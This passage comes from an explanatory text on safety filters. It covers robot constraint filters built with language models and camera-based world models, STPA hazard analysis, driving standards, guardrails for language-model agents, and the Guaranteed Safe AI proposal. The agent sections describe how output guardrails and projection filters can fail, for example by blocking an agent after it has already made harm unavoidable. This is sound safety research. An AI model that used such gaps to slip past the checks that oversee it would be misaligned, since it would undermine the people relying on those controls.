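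The filter solves a quadratic program that keeps the joint velocities as close as possible to the operator's command. This is a projection with an added term that discourages tilting. The test used eight combinations of scene and held object, with five recorded operator trajectories for each. When the arm carried water near books, it broke a constraint in 70% of time steps without a filter and in 65% with a filter that only prevented collisions. With the semantic filter, no violations occurred in any of the 40 runs.

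Brunke and colleagues counted violations against the constraints that the language model had written, so a missing constraint couldn't lower the score. They separately compared the model's constraints with a set of more than 50 correct ones. When the software asked about one relation at a time, the model found 99% of the correct constraints, but only 60% of those it proposed were correct. When the software asked for everything at once, the model found 78%, and 29% of its proposals were correct. At the better rates, the model would add about 33 false constraints in a kitchen with 50 true ones, and would miss an average of one true constraint for every two such kitchens. Results in new kitchens may be worse, because the researchers had adjusted the wording of the question until they were satisfied with the accuracy.

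False constraints make the arm take longer and may leave it with no path, while a missing constraint leaves the laptop unprotected. The rule against tilting a cup is also only a penalty, so the filter can allow some tilt to follow the operator's command more closely. The penalty slowed the arm's rotation by about 75% at the median, but it doesn't guarantee that the water stays in the cup.

Some rules depend on the household, so no model can include them in advance. In *Updating Robot Safety Representations Online from Natural Language Feedback* (Santos, Li and colleagues, 2024), a person tells a moving wheeled robot what to avoid. An object detector finds the described object in the camera image, and the software projects its outline onto the floor and adds that area to the failure set. The software then updates the Hamilton-Jacobi value function, starting from the old values because most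 of them stay the same.

The size of the forbidden area depends heavily on how the command is worded. In a simulated living room with an exercise corner, the command to avoid the "floormat and weights" produced a forbidden area 0.83 times the true size, while "exercise station" produced one 4.04 times the true size, which covered most of the room. A command can also take effect too late. The update took 3 seconds in one test, during which a robot at its top speed of 1 metre per second would travel 3 metres under the old constraints. A command given 12 seconds into the run came too late for the robot to stay out of the area.

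In a test on a real robot with caution tape on the floor, only the version that combined language with a safety filter avoided both the taped area and the physical obstacles. It reached the goal in 26 seconds, compared with 18 for a planner that drove through the tape. A planner that received the same instruction but had no filter avoided the tape but hit an obstacle. Even the best version relies on somebody noticing the hazard and describing it in time, which a worker who has collapsed out of sight can't do.

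### Learning to recognise harm from camera images

Some harms, such as sweets spilling from an open bag, are easy to see but hard to write as an inequality. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, use labelled images to identify such failures. They train a *world model*, a neural network that compresses each camera image into a list of numbers, the *latent state*, and predicts how an action will change it. A second network learns from the labels which latent states represent a failure.

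The rest follows the reachability method. The software computes a value function over latent states, using the world model's predictions in place of equations of motion. If the proposed action would lead to a state whose value is too low, the filter substitutes the safest action according to the value function, rather than projecting the proposed action onto a safe set. The filter can classify a state as unsafe before any visible harm has occurred. In one simulated run, it did so at step 14, when two blocks began to tip, and they had fallen by step 28.

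In the real-world test, a robot arm had to pick up an open bag of Skittles. The training data consisted of 1,000 recordings of random movements, 150 of safe lifts and 150 of spills. The researchers deliberately trained a bad policy on demonstrations with a sealed bag, so that it learned to lift the bag from the wrong end. The filter reduced the number of runs with a spill by 64%, from eleven to four out of 15. In three of those four, less than 5% of the sweets fell out, whereas the unfiltered policy often spilled about 85%.

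Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that any assurance from such a filter holds only relative to the training data. If a dangerous situation is missing from that data, the world model may wrongly predict a harmless outcome. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) show this in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*. When a simulated car drove into a hazard missing from the training data, the world model predicted that the car would jump to a safe place on the other side.

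To fix this, they add unfamiliar situations to the failure set. They train several networks to predict the next latent state and measure how much the predictions disagree. They set the limit on disagreement using *conformal prediction*, which compares new cases with recordings held back from training. With 19 such recordings, for example, the limit could be their largest disagreement score. A new recording from the same source then has at most a 5% chance of exceeding it.

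They tested this on a simulated arm that had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without dropping the top one. Over 1,000 runs per method, the results were:

| Filter | Succeeded safely | Failed | Didn't finish | Actions changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Known failures and unfamiliar situations | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |

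The last filter halved the failure rate to one run in five, but it intervened about five times as often as the plain one and left more runs unfinished. The conformal guarantee doesn't cover the remaining failures, because it limits false alarms in familiar situations, not the number of dangers the filter misses. Seo and colleagues add that the world model can be wrong even where its predictions agree with one another.

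Unfamiliarity is also a poor stand-in for some harms. If the training recordings often show a person's hand beside the stack, and nobody labelled contact with the hand as a failure, then hitting the hand is familiar and the filter would allow it.

### Analysing the task before the machine runs

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) starts from the losses that people want to prevent and works back to the commands that could cause them, without needing recordings of accidents. Leveson developed it from her view that accidents are control problems. For example, a team could apply it to a care-home robot that carries open cups of hot tea.

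The team first lists the losses, such as a burned resident, and the hazards that could lead to them, such as hot tea leaving the cup near a person. Next, the team draws the control structure, which shows who commands what and what information comes back. A nurse sends the robot to a room, a planner proposes a speed, a filter corrects it, and the motors carry it out. Cameras and wheel sensors send back data, but the team can see from the drawing that nothing measures how full the cup is.

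The team then asks how each command could cause a hazard. STPA prescribes four cases to check, which for the braking command might give:

| How the command can be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Missing when the situation requires it | The robot doesn't brake for a resident who steps in front of it |
| Present when it does harm | The robot brakes hard with a full cup beside a resident |
| Too early, too late or out of order | The robot starts handing over the cup before it has braked |
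| Too short or too long | The robot releases its brakes on a ramp while the resident is taking the cup |

To turn the second row into a constraint, the team has to know how hard the braking can be before the tea spills. Under steady braking at a, the tea rises by ra/g at the front of the cup, where r is the cup's radius and g is the acceleration of gravity. With a radius of 4 centimetres and 1 centimetre of free space below the rim, the tea spills at about 2.5 metres per second squared. If the braking starts suddenly, the tea sloshes to roughly twice that height, so 1.2 metres per second squared is a more realistic limit.

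But the first row still requires the robot to stop in time. Let d be the distance to the resident and v the robot's speed. A robot that never brakes harder than 1.2 needs the barrier function

h = d − v²/(2 × 1.2)

which is the car's barrier function with weaker brakes. At 0.3 metres from a resident, the robot may move at no more than about 0.85 metres per second. A filter that considered only collisions, with brakes that could reach 5, would allow 1.7.

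If a resident steps out 0.3 metres ahead of a robot carrying tea at 1 metre per second, the robot must either spill the tea or hit the resident. A lid on the cup would resolve this conflict, which no projection can do. The team can choose the lid when using STPA because it covers the whole system, but they would never find that option with a method that only looks for constraints.

The last step is to look for reasons an unsafe command might occur. A nurse might overfill the cup, or the robot might carry a wider cup than the one the team measured. Each reason can lead to a further requirement, such as treating every cup as full to the brim unless a scale shows otherwise. The quality of the analysis depends on the people doing it. Nobody has a complete list of hazards to check against, so a team can't prove that its analysis is complete.

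Designers can shorten the list by narrowing the conditions the machine is meant for, called its *operational design domain*, and leaving out hazards that arise only under other conditions. For an automated car, the domain might include certain roads, dry weather and daylight. For the tea robot, it might be level indoor floors, one type of cup and no small children. But something has to keep the robot within its domain. If a visitor brings a toddler, the robot has to detect the child and stop safely, so the restriction itself becomes a constraint that depends on sensors.

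For road vehicles, the standard ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, while ISO 26262 covers those caused by faults. The hazards in ISO 21448 can come from gaps in the specification, performance limits such as a camera that can't see into low sun, or misuse that designers could have foreseen. The standard divides driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether engineers know about them. Engineers deal with known hazards by changing the design or narrowing the operational design domain. They have to search for unknown ones, partly by test driving.

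In that search, a fleet has to drive about 3 million kilometres without meeting an unknown hazard to show with 95% confidence that such hazards occur less than once in a million kilometres. The roads also have to resemble those where the cars will operate, and a software update that changes how the car drives may make the earlier driving irrelevant. Simulation can cover more distance, but a simulator contains only the hazards that somebody put into it or that its other parts happen to produce.

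### Filters for language models and software agents

A software agent built on a language model also proposes actions, such as sending an email, paying a bill or deleting a file. The usual guardrail classifies each output and blocks it if it looks harmful. As with the car, an action can look harmless now but make later harm unavoidable. Suppose an agent moves the only copy of a folder to temporary storage, which the system empties at midnight. If a guardrail then blocks the agent's next step and ends the task, the folder is lost.

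*From Refusal to Recovery* (2025) builds guardrails as safety filters that work on a latent state. Reinforcement learning on the outcomes of simulated tasks trains them to detect a course of action that leads to harm and correct it, instead of only refusing. The same guardrail can work with different agents without retraining them. In simulated driving, online shopping and assistant tasks, they did better than flag-and-block guardrails on both safety and task performance. However, they need a simulator that reliably detects harm, which many tasks lack, and each guardrail enforces a fixed specification.

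The projection theorem is hard to apply to such agents because the state has to include everything that affects what happens next, such as the conversation, files, account balances and what other people are about to do. The agent sees only part of this, and a learned latent state can summarise only what the agent has seen.

Measuring the distance between actions is also a problem. If distance is the number of changed characters, "pay 100" is very close to "pay 1000" and far from "transfer a hundred". A distance based on meaning, computed by a neural network, would handle these examples better, but it might still place "delete the backup" near "don't delete the backup" because both concern the same thing. The distance should reflect how much the consequences differ, and the filter would have to predict the consequences to measure that.

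The set of safe actions isn't convex, because there is no action halfway between sending an email and not sending it. Projection can still be applied to some numbers within an action. If the agent may spend at most 500 and proposes to pay 800, clipping reduces the payment to 500. That payment is within the limit, but it could be worse than paying nothing, because the seller may keep it as a deposit and cancel the order.

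The set of allowed choices is convex again if the filter changes the probabilities of actions instead of the actions themselves. For example, a model might assign probabilities of 0.7 to deleting a folder, 0.2 to archiving it and 0.1 to asking the user. The distributions that give deletion zero probability form a convex set, because any mixture of two of them also gives it zero probability. If we measure the distance of a new distribution q from the original p by the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, the sum of q log(q/p) over all actions, the closest distribution in the set keeps the remaining options in proportion, with 2/3 for archiving and 1/3 for asking. The distributional mask does this for robots.

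The calculation is exact and takes little compute, but it needs a list of forbidden actions. If the archive is public and the folder contains medical records, the filter has raised the probability of serious harm from 0.2 to 0.67.

### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes making formal specifications of harm a basis for AI safety in general. The approach has three parts. A *world model*, here an explicit mathematical description, gives the effects of the system's actions. A *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* checks a proof that the system meets the specification within the world model. For the car, the world model would be the equations of motion, the specification would be the rule d ≥ 0, and the verifier would check the proof that h never becomes negative.

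Dalrymple and colleagues argue that AI systems may soon be at least as safety-critical as infrastructure that already has to meet high standards, and should meet standards at least as strict. Above some threshold of risk or capability, they would place the burden of proof on developers. That would be a large change from testing a system and releasing it if nothing bad turns up. It would also force developers to state what they count as harm, so others could criticise the definition before an accident.

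Critics doubt that anyone can build the world model. Andrew Dickson argued in a 2024 essay, *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, that proofs apply to models and not directly to the world, and that many of the most feared threats are too complex to model or measure well enough. A verifier can calculate a car's stopping distance from a few numbers, but to prove that a new DNA sequence is harmless, it would need a model of what the sequence does in a human body, and no such model exists.

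One reply is that a guarantee doesn't have to be absolute. The proposal is for quantitative guarantees, so a proven upper limit on the probability of harm would count. The world model can also be deliberately vague, allowing for every outcome that scientists can't rule out. The robust barrier condition does the same on a small scale by allowing for braking errors. But allowing for more outcomes makes the constraint more restrictive, as the car's much longer stopping distances showed. For the DNA sequence, the verifier might have to reject almost everything.

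Restricting what the system can do is more promising. An AI system that can only set 12 flows in a cooling plant needs a model of the plant and its buildings, not of the whole world. Engineers already verify parts of such systems. The difficulty remains for the kind of system that worries people most, a general assistant that can write to anyone and run any program.

Supporters also expect AI to help write the models and find the proofs. Nobody would have to trust the AI system that found a proof, because a small, well-tested program can check each step. That program can't check whether the specification describes harm, so people have to judge that by reading it, and a specification long enough to cover an assistant's possible effects may be too long for anyone to review properly. Even a one-line specification can be wrong. For example, a verifier would have accepted a proof that projection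 keeps the robot behind its diagonal line, whether or not a bystander was present.
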